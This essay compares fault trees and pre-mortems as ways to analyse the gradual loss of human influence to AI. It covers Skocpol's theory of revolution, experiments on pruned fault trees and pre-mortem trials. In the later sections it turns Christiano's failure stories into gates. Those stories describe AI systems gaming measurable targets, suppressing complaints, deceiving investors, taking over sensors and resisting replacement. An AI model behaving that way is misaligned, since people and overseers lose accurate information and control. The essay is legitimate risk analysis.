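Goertz and Mahoney show that Skocpol's critics misread the gates. Barbara Geddes looked for a direct correlation between foreign pressure and revolution. But a weak correlation is not evidence against an OR gate, since a strong dominant class or a backward economy could take its place. Michael Burawoy treated all the causes beneath the two main conditions as necessary, but Skocpol's theory required only one cause for each condition.

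Many of the cases fell between clear revolution and clear failure, so Goertz and Mahoney used fuzzy sets. They scored each condition from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, according to how fully it was present. An AND gate takes the lowest score among its inputs, and an OR gate takes the highest.

They scored revolution itself in two ways. Skocpol defines a social revolution as a rapid transformation of both the state and the class structure, accompanied by revolts from below. The strict score is the lowest of the scores for these three parts, and the lenient score is their average.

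| Case | State breakdown | Peasant revolt | Both causes | Revolution, strict | Revolution, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Russia 1917 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| England | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Russia 1905 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Germany | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Prussia | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Japan | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

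The theory fits all eight cases if every score above 0.5 counts as true and the rest as false. The fuzzy test is more demanding. If the two causes are jointly sufficient, their combined score should be no higher than the score for revolution, and if a cause is necessary, its score should be no lower. Goertz and Mahoney allow an error of one step, or 0.25.

With the strict score, both causes pass the test for necessity, but Russia in 1905 and Prussia count against the claim that they are sufficient. With the lenient score, those two cases no longer count against sufficiency, but England and Japan show a fair degree of revolution without any peasant revolt, so peasant revolt no longer looks necessary. Goertz and Mahoney think the strict score is closer to what Skocpol meant, and conclude that the evidence substantially supports the theory.

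That support comes partly from the definition of a social revolution, which includes revolts from below as one of its three parts and so makes them necessary. The blog post *Skocpol on the Chinese Revolution* (2014) observes that Skocpol's tables of causes and outcomes mirror the definition. Goertz and Mahoney also took their scores from Skocpol's descriptions, so they tested whether the theory agrees with the book's account of history more than whether that account is correct.

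### Few cases and disputed scores

Changing one score by a single step can overturn the true-or-false result. Russia in 1905 has a score of 0.5 for state breakdown, which counts as false. At 0.75, it would count as true, and Russia would have had both causes without a revolution. Raising Prussia's score for peasant revolt by one step would have the same effect. Skocpol thought that Russia had come very close to revolution in 1905, so a higher score would be easy to defend.

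The cases also cover few of the possible combinations of causes. The five underlying causes can combine in 32 ways, and when the scores are converted to true or false, Skocpol's eight cases cover only seven of them. There is no evidence for the other 25. Some methodologists sympathise with Ragin's aims but think fuzzy scores and the related tools make them harder to achieve.

Ragin argued earlier, in the Comparative Politics Newsletter (1998), that a comparative method based on fuzzy logic analyses sufficient causes better than statistics does. In the same issue, the political scientist John Stephens pointed out that comparative and statistical methods can both suffer from a small number of cases and from Galton's problem, which arises because societies copy one another. If ten countries adopt the same policy because one of them did, they provide much less evidence than ten independent decisions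 would. The spread of AI would create this problem on a large scale, since many countries would be using the same few systems.

Critics also accuse comparative researchers of choosing cases by their outcome. Goertz and Mahoney, following Douglas Dion, answer that the usual statistical worry does not apply to necessary conditions. To test whether peasant revolt is necessary for revolution, a researcher should look at revolutions and check whether any happened without a peasant revolt. On the scores, they advise researchers to decide how the conditions combine before testing anything, and to justify that choice. Readers can then see which conclusions depend on the disagreement about Russia in 1905, even though the disagreement remains.

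### Did success depend on a sharp outcome or on past cases?

It helped to define the top event clearly. Critics could dispute individual claims in the research on nuclear war and extinction, even though neither event had ever happened. The outcome did not have to be sudden. Welfare states developed over many years, but researchers could set a threshold of three programmes out of four and compare countries that met it with countries that did not.

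A definition was enough to build a tree, but testing its gates required past cases. The nuclear-war tree was most convincing on false alarms, which had years of records, and least convincing on a leader's decision to launch, which had one close precedent. Barrett and Baum had no precedents for superintelligence and had to leave two gates undecided. Skocpol's theory had three revolutions and five near misses, enough to test the gates but too few for the results to hold up when the scores changed slightly.

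No past case of gradual disempowerment is complete, so researchers can't test whether a condition is necessary by examining cases in which the outcome occurred, as they can for revolutions. They could still refute the claim that a cut set is sufficient if a country met every condition in the set and its people later regained their influence.

They could also compare partial losses, such as the collapse of trade unions or a state's shift from taxes to oil revenue, and check whether people regained influence through another channel. That would give some evidence for choosing between AND and OR gates. But these countries, like Norway, all still needed most of their people, so the comparisons couldn't test the situation Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on.

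## What do people leave out of fault trees and pre-mortems?

A researcher who studies revolutions can find an overlooked cause by reading about another revolution. Gradual disempowerment has no complete past cases, so an analyst has to think of the causes unaided. Any cause the analyst fails to think of will be missing from the fault tree, even if every gate in it is right. Pre-mortems depend on imagination in the same way. Psychologists have tested both methods, mostly on small and familiar problems.

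### A car that won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start and asked how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. The full tree had six main branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two groups saw pruned trees, each missing three of the six main branches.

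| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
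| Correct share for "all other problems" | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The last row adds the share of the missing branches to the original 7.8%. In the first pruned tree, the missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points, but "all other problems" rose by only about 6. The students gave the rest to the branches they could see. In a second study, the researchers got the same result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures less likely overall.

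The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned tree. The mechanics' estimate for "all other problems" rose from 6.0% to 21.5%, when it should have reached 44.1%. They moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students who saw the same pruned tree moved 16%. Slovic and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in calling the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, though the groups were small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of experts and lay people, likewise found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

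The "correct" shares come from the students and mechanics who saw the full tree, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates depend on which branches they see, but it doesn't show that the full tree produced accurate estimates. People who saw the full tree may also have given too small a share to "all other problems."

The case of the 200 rulers with automated police showed that the tree for gradual disempowerment had a gap of this kind. Someone who had seen only the tree's six events would probably have given "anything else" too small a share.

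### Why a missing branch is hard to notice

Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The first is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A student who sees no ignition branch may not think of ignition faults.

The second is ambiguity about where a fault belongs. If the tree has no branch for the starting system, a student might count a dead starter motor as a battery problem. The battery's share would then grow even though the student hadn't forgotten anything.

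The third is credibility. The instructions in the 1978 experiment called the branches "major deficiencies", although they added that the list was probably incomplete. A student who trusted the researchers had some reason to assume that everything left out was minor.

To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story and studied how people thought of causes separately from how they sorted them into categories. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to the accuracy of such estimates, and that ambiguity can add to the problem. Warning readers that a tree is incomplete probably won't solve this, because the warning doesn't bring the missing causes to mind.

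Availability also affects which causes people think of first. Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to estimate how often each of 41 causes of death occurs. The participants thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, although strokes killed about 11 times as many. People tended to overestimate dramatic causes and underestimate unspectacular ones that kill one person at a time.

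Newspapers had a similar bias. In two American papers, articles about accidents outnumbered articles about disease by more than three to one, although disease killed about 16 times as many people. People's estimates closely matched the coverage, but Slovic and colleagues caution that public concern might also have shaped the coverage.

If the same bias affects lists of the ways people could lose influence, people will name coups and cyberattacks early and may never mention a ministry that stops training junior officials. Unprecedented events are even harder to imagine. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains could not conceive of floods that had never happened and treated the worst recent flood as an upper limit. Nobody has experience of a state that can do without its people, so everyone who tries to imagine one is in a similar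 position.

### Splitting a cause makes it seem likelier

An analyst can also distort an estimate by adding detail. Tversky and Koehler argue in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. People tend to give "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" a higher probability than "death from an accident", though both describe the same event. Tversky and Koehler call listing the cases in this way unpacking.

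In their theory, each description has a certain amount of support, which depends on how much evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is the support for A divided by the support for both:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking A or B usually increases its support. Suppose A is "people lose their influence by 2050", with a support of 2, and B is "people keep their influence", with a support of 8. Suppose also that listing the ways people could lose influence raises A's support to 4, and listing the ways they could keep it raises B's to 12. The table gives the judged chance that people lose their influence.

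| | Keeping influence: one phrase | Keeping influence: unpacked |
|---|---|---|
| Losing influence: one phrase | 2/10 = 20% | 2/14 = 14% |
| Losing influence: unpacked | 4/12 = 33% | 4/16 = 25% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice of diagram could affect an estimate. Someone who drew a fault tree, which unpacks only the failure, would arrive at 33%, while someone who drew a success tree, which unpacks only the success, would arrive at 14%, even though they agreed about the facts. Drawing both trees before estimating would at least treat the two outcomes alike.

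People give higher estimates for a detailed list even when they can't take the list as a hint that its items are important. Tversky and Koehler showed this by asking people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was obviously arbitrary, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Experience does not remove the effect. In one experiment, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people estimated the chance that a lost person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left gave higher estimates.

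Tversky and Koehler found that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. It might therefore help an analyst to ask in how many of 100 similar countries people would lose their influence, though the countries would be imaginary.

A fault tree can therefore make the causes it lists look too likely and the causes it omits look too unlikely, because people judge a cause to be more likely when it is spelled out. These errors might partly cancel out in the total probability, but people would still focus on the wrong safeguards.

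### What engineers have overlooked

Slovic and colleagues collected examples of what experts tend to miss, and several would be serious gaps in a fault tree. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the electrical cables for several safety systems ran close together, so a single fire damaged all five of the reactor's emergency core cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls.

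Two of the examples are closer to gradual disempowerment. Experts had long counted accidents to miners among the harms of burning coal, but were slow to discover the damage acid rain was doing to lakes and forests, because it was chronic and cumulative. Experts also fail to anticipate how people will respond to a safety measure. Dams and levees make floods rarer, which encourages people to build on the flood plain. A flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is higher than before.

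Experts are also too sure of their estimates. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some unknown number, the number falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven missed. If their ranges had been as reliable as they believed, and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1%. The group that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study was certain the study's margins of error were too narrow but could not say by how much.

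Analysts leave out some causes when they decide where the system ends. Vesely and colleagues use the example of a telephone. An analyst who wants to know why the bell is too quiet can stop at the instrument, but one who wants to explain static on the line may have to include the whole local network. The top event for gradual disempowerment concerned "people in this country", which puts foreign governments outside the boundary. But competition with other states is one of the main reasons Kulveit and colleagues expect states to replace people.

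The boundary can also be a time limit. In another of the handbook's examples, someone who trades in a car every two years needs a different maintenance policy from someone who plans to keep it as long as possible. Similarly, a tree that covers only the years up to 2050 could leave out neglect that does damage in 2060.

The handbook also warns that when a calculated probability is extremely small, the system is more likely to fail in a way the analyst has not considered. For example, the calculation that gave the three redundant pumps a one-in-a-billion chance of failing together left out their shared manufacturing flaw.

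The warning matters less for a tree that already gives a high probability. Suppose the tree for gradual disempowerment omits a route with an independent 5% chance of happening. If the tree has an OR gate at the top, including the route raises the chance of the top event from 65.7% to 67.4%. If it has an AND gate, including the route nearly triples the chance, from 2.7% to 7.6%. Omissions therefore most weaken the argument that people are safe because so many things would have to go wrong.

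### How a pre-mortem works

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the pre-mortem as the opposite of a post-mortem, because it takes place while the project can still be saved. Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone spends a few minutes silently writing down every reason they can think of. The project manager then reads out one reason, and the others each add a different one, until the leader has recorded them all. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

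Asking "What did go wrong?" instead of "What might go wrong?" is meant to make criticism safe. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software to help military planners organise air campaigns. A member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

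In that case, people in the room already knew the problem and the solution, whereas people in the pruned-tree experiments failed to think of a cause at all. A pre-mortem inside a ministry might reveal that officials no longer read appeals against an AI system's decisions, because some staff would know. It is less clear that a pre-mortem would reveal anything nobody there had noticed.

Klein's examples also include a slow failure. An executive at a very large company explained that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded after the chief executive retired. Anyone could tell that story, even though an engineer would struggle to find a component in it that broke.

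### The claim of a 30% improvement

Advocates of the pre-mortem often say it makes people 30% better at finding risks. The figure comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

*The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out that Mitchell and colleagues found only that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined it might happen. The study did not assess how good the reasons were, so the extra ones could all be wrong.

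The claim has kept changing as others repeat it. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, cites Klein's article for an improvement of "up to 30%" in identifying risks.

Asking people to imagine that a plan has already failed makes the failure certain and also has them look back from a later date. *The premortem* attributes the extra reasons people give to the certainty. If that is right, a leader could tell people that a plan is sure to fail and ask them why, without having them imagine looking back from 2050, which is hard to do convincingly.

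Explaining a failure may also make it feel more likely. Similarly, Fischhoff and Beyth found that people think an event was more probable once they hear that it happened.

### Trials of the pre-mortem

*The premortem* describes two larger experiments. In the first, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak and asked each to evaluate it in one of five ways. Those who did a pre-mortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. After the students suggested improvements, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

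Whether the loss of confidence was a benefit depends on the plan. People tend to be overconfident about plans, so doubt will often help, but a method that lowered confidence in every plan would also lead people to abandon good ones. The students' confidence may have recovered because they fixed real weaknesses, or simply because they felt better after proposing something.

In the second experiment, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Senior academics, who did not know which method a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 on both.

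The pre-mortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. The exercise came from a real project, so the judges could also check the teams' lists against what had gone wrong. The pre-mortem teams found more of the "black swans", the rare and potentially catastrophic problems that the original project had missed. This check against real events is much better evidence than a count of reasons. But it comes from one project, and 101 people make only 17 to 25 teams.

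It is also unclear which part of the method helped. In Klein's version, people write alone before anyone speaks, whereas people who brainstorm usually talk from the start. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, cite an analysis of earlier studies which found that groups produce fewer distinct ideas when they brainstorm together than when their members work separately. Some of the advantage may therefore come from writing alone rather than from imagining failure.

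Keysor and colleagues ran two small experiments, both about an email telling students to change their passwords within five days after a possible security breach. In the first, 53 students imagined that this plan had failed catastrophically, imagined that it had succeeded, or did an unrelated task. Only those who imagined failure lost significantly more confidence in the plan than the students who did the unrelated task. Both imagined outcomes were certain, so certainty alone can't explain the drop. In the second experiment, 43 students did a pre-mortem alone or in a group. Their confidence didn't differ significantly, but with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

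Keysor and colleagues suggest that the pre-mortem led to better ideas, but the results they report are ratings of confidence and understanding. They leave the quality of the reasons and solutions to future studies.

### Thirty-nine pre-mortems at a nuclear site

EFCOG's report covers 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina, over almost eight years. Team members wrote in silence for up to 20 minutes, stopping when fewer than a fifth of them were still writing. Some teams included a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who was likely to challenge its assumptions. A session took about three hours and produced 32 risks on average, with a range of 11 to 60.

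Project teams later reviewed their work piece by piece, from design and permits to construction, testing and so on. Of the 425 risks that ended up in the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from the pre-mortems and 112 from these later reviews. The two sets contained similar proportions of major, moderate and minor risks, so teams found major risks in the later reviews too.

A team that had stopped after its pre-mortem would have missed about a quarter of the risks it eventually recorded. EFCOG suggests that the later reviews may have found more because the teams knew more about their projects by then, and because the reviewers worked from lists of topics that directed their attention to each part of the project in turn. A fault tree directs attention in a similar way, although the Savannah River reviews did not use gates or cut sets.

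The 74% does not show that pre-mortems are better than systematic reviews. The pre-mortems came first, so they were credited with every risk that both methods would have found. If the reviews had come first, they might have had the larger share. The registers also list risks that people expected, not problems that occurred.

None of these studies tested a fault tree against a pre-mortem. The pruned-tree experiments measured how people judged a finished tree, while the pre-mortem trials measured what people produced or how confident they felt. A fair comparison would give similar teams the same problem and the same time, then check the causes each team listed against what really happened.

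### From a password to a society

All of these experiments concerned problems that are small compared with the loss of human influence. The outcomes were things like whether a car starts or whether a student changes a password within five days. In *Improving Planning*, Peabody (2017) moved closer to real conditions by having 52 army cadets plan and carry out six field exercises, with half using pre-mortems and half a standard military method, but these exercises had tight time limits. None of the studies asked people to explain an outcome that had taken decades, or one that had happened only partly.

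Both differences could matter. Klein's leader announces a spectacular failure, and the Savannah River facilitators told teams to picture lawsuits, dismissals and colleagues avoiding each other's eyes. If people gradually lost their influence, most of them might be comfortable, and some would deny that anything had failed. A leader would have to describe the loss precisely before asking for reasons, which raises the same problem as choosing a top event. It would be easier to tell people to imagine a spectacular collapse, but they would probably give reasons for a different outcome.

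The participants would also know less. An engineer at Savannah River can draw on previous projects, and a colleague who has kept quiet may know which part of the plan is weak, but nobody has worked in an economy that doesn't need workers. The exercise could include judges, union organisers and tax officials, who know how each kind of influence works today, and outsiders, who might question what those insiders take for granted, but all of them would still be guessing about 2050.

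Researchers could test how well the two methods handle slow and partial outcomes by using a real case, as Gallop and colleagues did with the torpedo. They could tell two teams about an unnamed country whose trade unions were strong in 1970 and weak by 2000, then ask one team to draw a fault tree and the other to hold a pre-mortem. Judges could compare the teams' causes with those historians have identified. Scoring would be harder than it was for the torpedo, because historians disagree about why unions declined, and a team might name a real cause that historians had missed.

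## What does each method find in the same story, and where would it intervene?

Without such a trial, we can compare the two methods on one published story, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted the usual picture of a malicious AI system that takes its makers by surprise, and described two other ways AI could go wrong. One is a slow loss of control, an idea that Kulveit and colleagues have since developed at much greater length. Christiano wrote alone, without a team or facilitator, but the result has the form of a pre-mortem.

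### A story of slow failure

Christiano starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob can't find out that way whether voting for her would help create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies, but only for goals that someone can measure.

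Institutions therefore give AI systems measurable targets, such as profit or a low rate of reported crime, that stand in for what people want. The results are good at first, but then the AI systems find easier ways to hit the targets. Companies make more money by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Advisers convince investors that their money has changed the world when it hasn't.

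At first, people notice these problems, choose better targets and ban the worst abuses. Eventually this work becomes too complex for them, so they automate it, and the new systems have measurable targets of their own. Popular movements push for reform without a clear idea of what to change. Some states slow down and fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong, since most people are getting richer and the AI systems' behaviour looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that society has gone off course. In the end, human values are only one influence on the future, and a fairly weak one.

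### Turning the story into gates

Sam Clarke broke the story into five steps in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020). First, measurable goals are easier to pursue. Second, machine learning is especially good at pursuing them. Third, people give AI systems measurable targets. Fourth, they give those systems more and more power. Fifth, the targets diverge from what people want, when it is too late to take the power back.

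Clarke noticed that Christiano had not fully explained why it would be too late, and suggested five reasons. Three would delay a response, and two would make the loss permanent. An analyst can combine Clarke's steps and reasons in a fault tree whose top event is "People permanently lose the ability to steer society". An AND gate joins four conditions.

| Condition | Basic events |
|---|---|
| AI systems with measurable targets run much of business and government | **Targets** |
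| The targets come apart from what people want | **Gap** |
| People respond too late (OR) | **Competition:** anyone who gives up AI falls behind |
| | **Lobbying:** those who profit from AI block new rules |
| | **Doubt:** people can't agree that anything is wrong |
| The loss becomes permanent (OR) | **Dependence:** society can't run without the systems, and people have lost the skills to replace them |
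| | **Resistance:** the systems oppose attempts to change them |

Each minimal cut set contains "targets", "gap", one cause of delay and one cause of permanence, so there are 1 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 of them. One is {targets, gap, competition, resistance}.

Christiano's story includes every basic event except dependence, so its events form a cut set, but not all of them are needed. If the gates are right, the story would end the same way even if nobody had lobbied, or if everyone had agreed that something was wrong. A reader can't tell this from the story, because every event in it seems to matter.

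The gates also leave out parts of the story, such as the order of events. The targets work well at first, which is why people hand over more power, and the gap opens later. If it had opened in the first year, people would probably have cancelled the project. Clarke gives the example of CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and judge their officers. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers who were interviewed put the real fall at around 40%. The manipulation eventually came to light, partly because outsiders can question police officers. It may be harder to catch an AI system doing the same thing.

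A basic event in a fault tree might read "police departments keep using a biased algorithm". Clarke also explains why a police chief who knew about the bias might keep the algorithm anyway. It is cheaper than hiring staff, and the chief's career would suffer if reported crime rose without it. Someone who wants to change the chief's decision needs to know these reasons.

### Which steps could the story do without?

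An analyst can ask of each event whether something else could have had the same effect. Christiano assumes that nobody has solved "intent alignment", the problem of making AI systems try to do what their operators want, but Clarke suspects that the story could happen even if somebody had. Kulveit and colleagues describe a route that needs no faulty targets, because society could drift away from human interests while every AI system follows its instructions. "Targets" and "gap" are therefore necessary for Christiano's route, but not for the loss of human influence in general.

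Christiano later changed parts of the story, showing that it does not depend on a careless response. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), society handles AI much more competently. People audit the auditors, check every report against cameras and satellites, and penalise AI systems whenever a fraud comes to light. The systems learn to prevent any problem from being reported. Eventually they take over the sensors, and people are dead or powerless while every indicator looks perfect.

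Christiano also thought that it makes little difference how much the AI systems rely on planning or deduction, but that speed matters a great deal. The story takes about three years to go from a slightly strange world to one that changes too fast to follow. Christiano thought the story would be much less frightening if this took far longer, because people would have time to solve the problems.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single person or AI system is the cause.

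These variations show what experienced writers find plausible, which is weaker evidence than a real case. Clarke looked for historical cases of the same five mechanisms.

| Case | Causes of delay | Causes of permanence |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Competition, lobbying, doubt | Physical changes to the climate |
| The adoption of farming | Competition | Dependence |
| The colonisation of New Zealand | Competition, doubt | Resistance |

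New Zealand is the closest match. In 1769, the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and each tribe had a strong reason to buy guns, because rivals with guns devastated tribes without them. But the tribes paid with land, and more settlers arrived to farm it. In 1848 alone, the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once the settlers were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to keep control. As in Christiano's story, the benefits came first, and opposition came only when the change was hard to reverse.

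Competition appears in all three cases, so it may matter more than lobbying or doubt. The adoption of farming suggests that competition can delay a response by itself, but none of the cases shows this for lobbying or doubt. Clarke chose the three cases to illustrate the mechanisms and recommends looking for others in which the same mechanisms failed to lock anything in. Without those, the cases can't show how often a society escapes lock-in.

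### What each method finds

| Task | Story | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary conditions | Every event looks necessary | Separates replaceable events from those in every cut set |
| Common causes | Can reveal a cause that nobody had listed | Shows how much a listed cause matters |
| Places to intervene | Suggests who could act, and when | Shows which sets of measures would be enough |

The tree is better at finding necessary conditions and can also settle arguments about what counts as a separate route. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai listed scenarios the story missed. In one, AI propaganda leaves everyone effectively insane. In another, AI-run companies merge until a single AI system controls a whole economy and turns against humanity. Christiano replied that the mergers would only make the risks in the story worse, whereas the propaganda was a different problem.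 Dai thought it was the other way round.

A scenario needs its own cut set if it could lead to the top event without the measurable targets, as the mergers could. The propaganda belongs to Christiano's route if AI systems spread it to hit a target such as time spent online, but not if a hostile government orders it. Dai also worried that readers would remember one vivid story as the main or only danger, much as people who saw a pruned fault tree gave too little weight to the missing branches.

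A story can also leave its ending unclear. In the same comments, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that a journalist had concluded the AI systems never take control by force. Christiano agreed there had been a miscommunication about the end state. Clarke found four possible endings, ranging from slow extinction to a world much better than today's, so an analyst would still have to choose a top event.

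The story shows a common cause that was absent from the tree for the three channels of influence. In Christiano's world, the targets are also the warning signals, so pursuing them both does the damage and hides it. For example, once a police force aims for few complaints, a low number of complaints no longer shows that the public is satisfied.

That tree treated the failure of strikes, votes and criticism as three separate events. But people need to know what is going on to use any of these well. Suppose a single event X, "people can no longer tell what is happening to them", makes all three useless. If N again stands for institutions in general no longer needing people, the long-disputed choice among the three gates no longer matters, because the only minimal cut set is {N, X} under each of them.

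This goes too far, because strikers can know exactly what is happening and still have no leverage. But an analyst can find a link between the branches in the story and should investigate it. The analyst could have worked out the consequences of X at any time, but only if someone had thought of X.

### Path sets and the success tree

The minimal cut sets of a success tree are the minimal path sets of the original fault tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest calling them "minimal prevention sets". The tree for Christiano's story has four:

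- {targets}
- {gap}
- {competition, lobbying, doubt}
- {dependence, resistance}

The most obvious problem in the story is that states that slow down alone fall behind. A treaty could fix that, but it would remove only competition, which is one of three causes of delay. Suppose each cause has an independent 50% chance of occurring. The chance that at least one occurs is 87.5%, and a perfect treaty would lower it only to 75%. The historical cases leave some hope that a treaty would do more. If competition turned out to be necessary for every serious delay, the OR gate would be wrong and a treaty would be enough.

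The path sets also show that one safeguard can be of little or no use without another. For example, to prevent the top event by replacing the AI systems, enough people must be trained to do their work, and the systems must not be able to resist replacement.

### Measuring importance

Preventing every event in a path set is enough to prevent the top event, but it may be impossible to prevent them all. Importance measures show how much each event matters separately. Birnbaum importance is the probability of the top event if a cause is certain to occur, minus the probability of the top event if that cause cannot occur.

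The next table applies this to the three channels and their common factor, that AI does nearly all work more cheaply than people. As before, the factor holds with probability 0.25, and people lose each channel with probability 0.9 if it holds and 0.1 if it doesn't.

| Chance of the top event | AND | 2-of-3 | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.183 | 0.264 | 0.453 |
| One channel impossible to lose | 0 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
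| One channel certain to be lost | 0.21 | 0.39 | 1 |
| **Birnbaum importance of the channel** | **0.21** | **0.18** | **0.61** |
| Common factor impossible | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.271 |
| Common factor certain | 0.729 | 0.972 | 0.999 |
| **Birnbaum importance of the factor** | **0.728** | **0.944** | **0.728** |

For example, if one channel is safe under the 2-of-3 gate, the top event happens only if people lose both of the others. The chance of this is 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.21.

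Fully protecting one channel removes the risk under AND, but lowers it by only 0.054 under 2-of-3 and 0.063 under OR, because people can still lose the other channels. Removing the common factor lowers the risk substantially under all three gates, by 0.182 under AND, 0.236 under 2-of-3 and 0.182 under OR. Someone who doesn't know which gate is right therefore has good reason to start with the common factor.

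Birnbaum importance can mislead anyone choosing what to prevent, because it doesn't depend on how likely the event is. A channel has its highest Birnbaum importance under OR, where losing it is a disaster, yet making it safe helps far more under AND. Stamatelatos and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the measure in two. Risk reduction worth is how far the risk falls if the event becomes impossible, and risk achievement worth is how far it rises if the event becomes certain. For a channel under OR, these are 0.063 and 0.547, which add up to its Birnbaum importance of 0.61. Risk reduction worth is the better guide to prevention, while risk achievement worth shows which losses most need a contingency plan.

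In many engineering studies, fewer than 20% of the basic events account for more than 90% of the risk. The important events often stand out so clearly that rough data are enough to find them. In the social tree, however, all three channels have the same numbers, so the calculation can't show which one to protect. An analyst who thought the political channel mattered most would have to put that belief into the tree before the results could reflect it.

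### Can anyone remove the common factor?

The calculation favours removing the common factor, but this may be the hardest option. Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* compares where people could act against six kinds of AI risk. For a sudden loss of control, Chin places most measures upstream, before anyone builds or releases a dangerous system. For a gradual loss, upstream action is difficult because the hazard is AI that is good at many tasks, which Chin calls "largely desirable". Most of the work would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

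Chin accepts the principle that whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost should do so, which favours upstream action, early in AI development, but concludes that such action is not enough by itself. The study gives good reason to expect political resistance to upstream action. However, because it follows only one pathway for each risk and gives no probabilities, it does not show how much downstream action could achieve.

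The worked tree gives a rough estimate of how much stronger institutions could help. Suppose nobody can stop AI from becoming cheaper than people, but stronger institutions reduce the chance of losing each channel in that case from 0.9 to 0.5. The chance of the top event then falls to 0.032 under AND, 0.146 under 2-of-3 and 0.422 under OR. This is about 83% of the reduction from keeping AI from becoming cheaper than people under AND, half of it under 2-of-3, and 17% under OR. Chin's advice is therefore much more promising if surviving channels can make up for lost ones.

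It also depends on which downstream measures people choose. Chin's pathway ends with people unable to afford basic necessities, which an income for every citizen would prevent. But the income might do nothing to preserve their influence, and could even weaken it.

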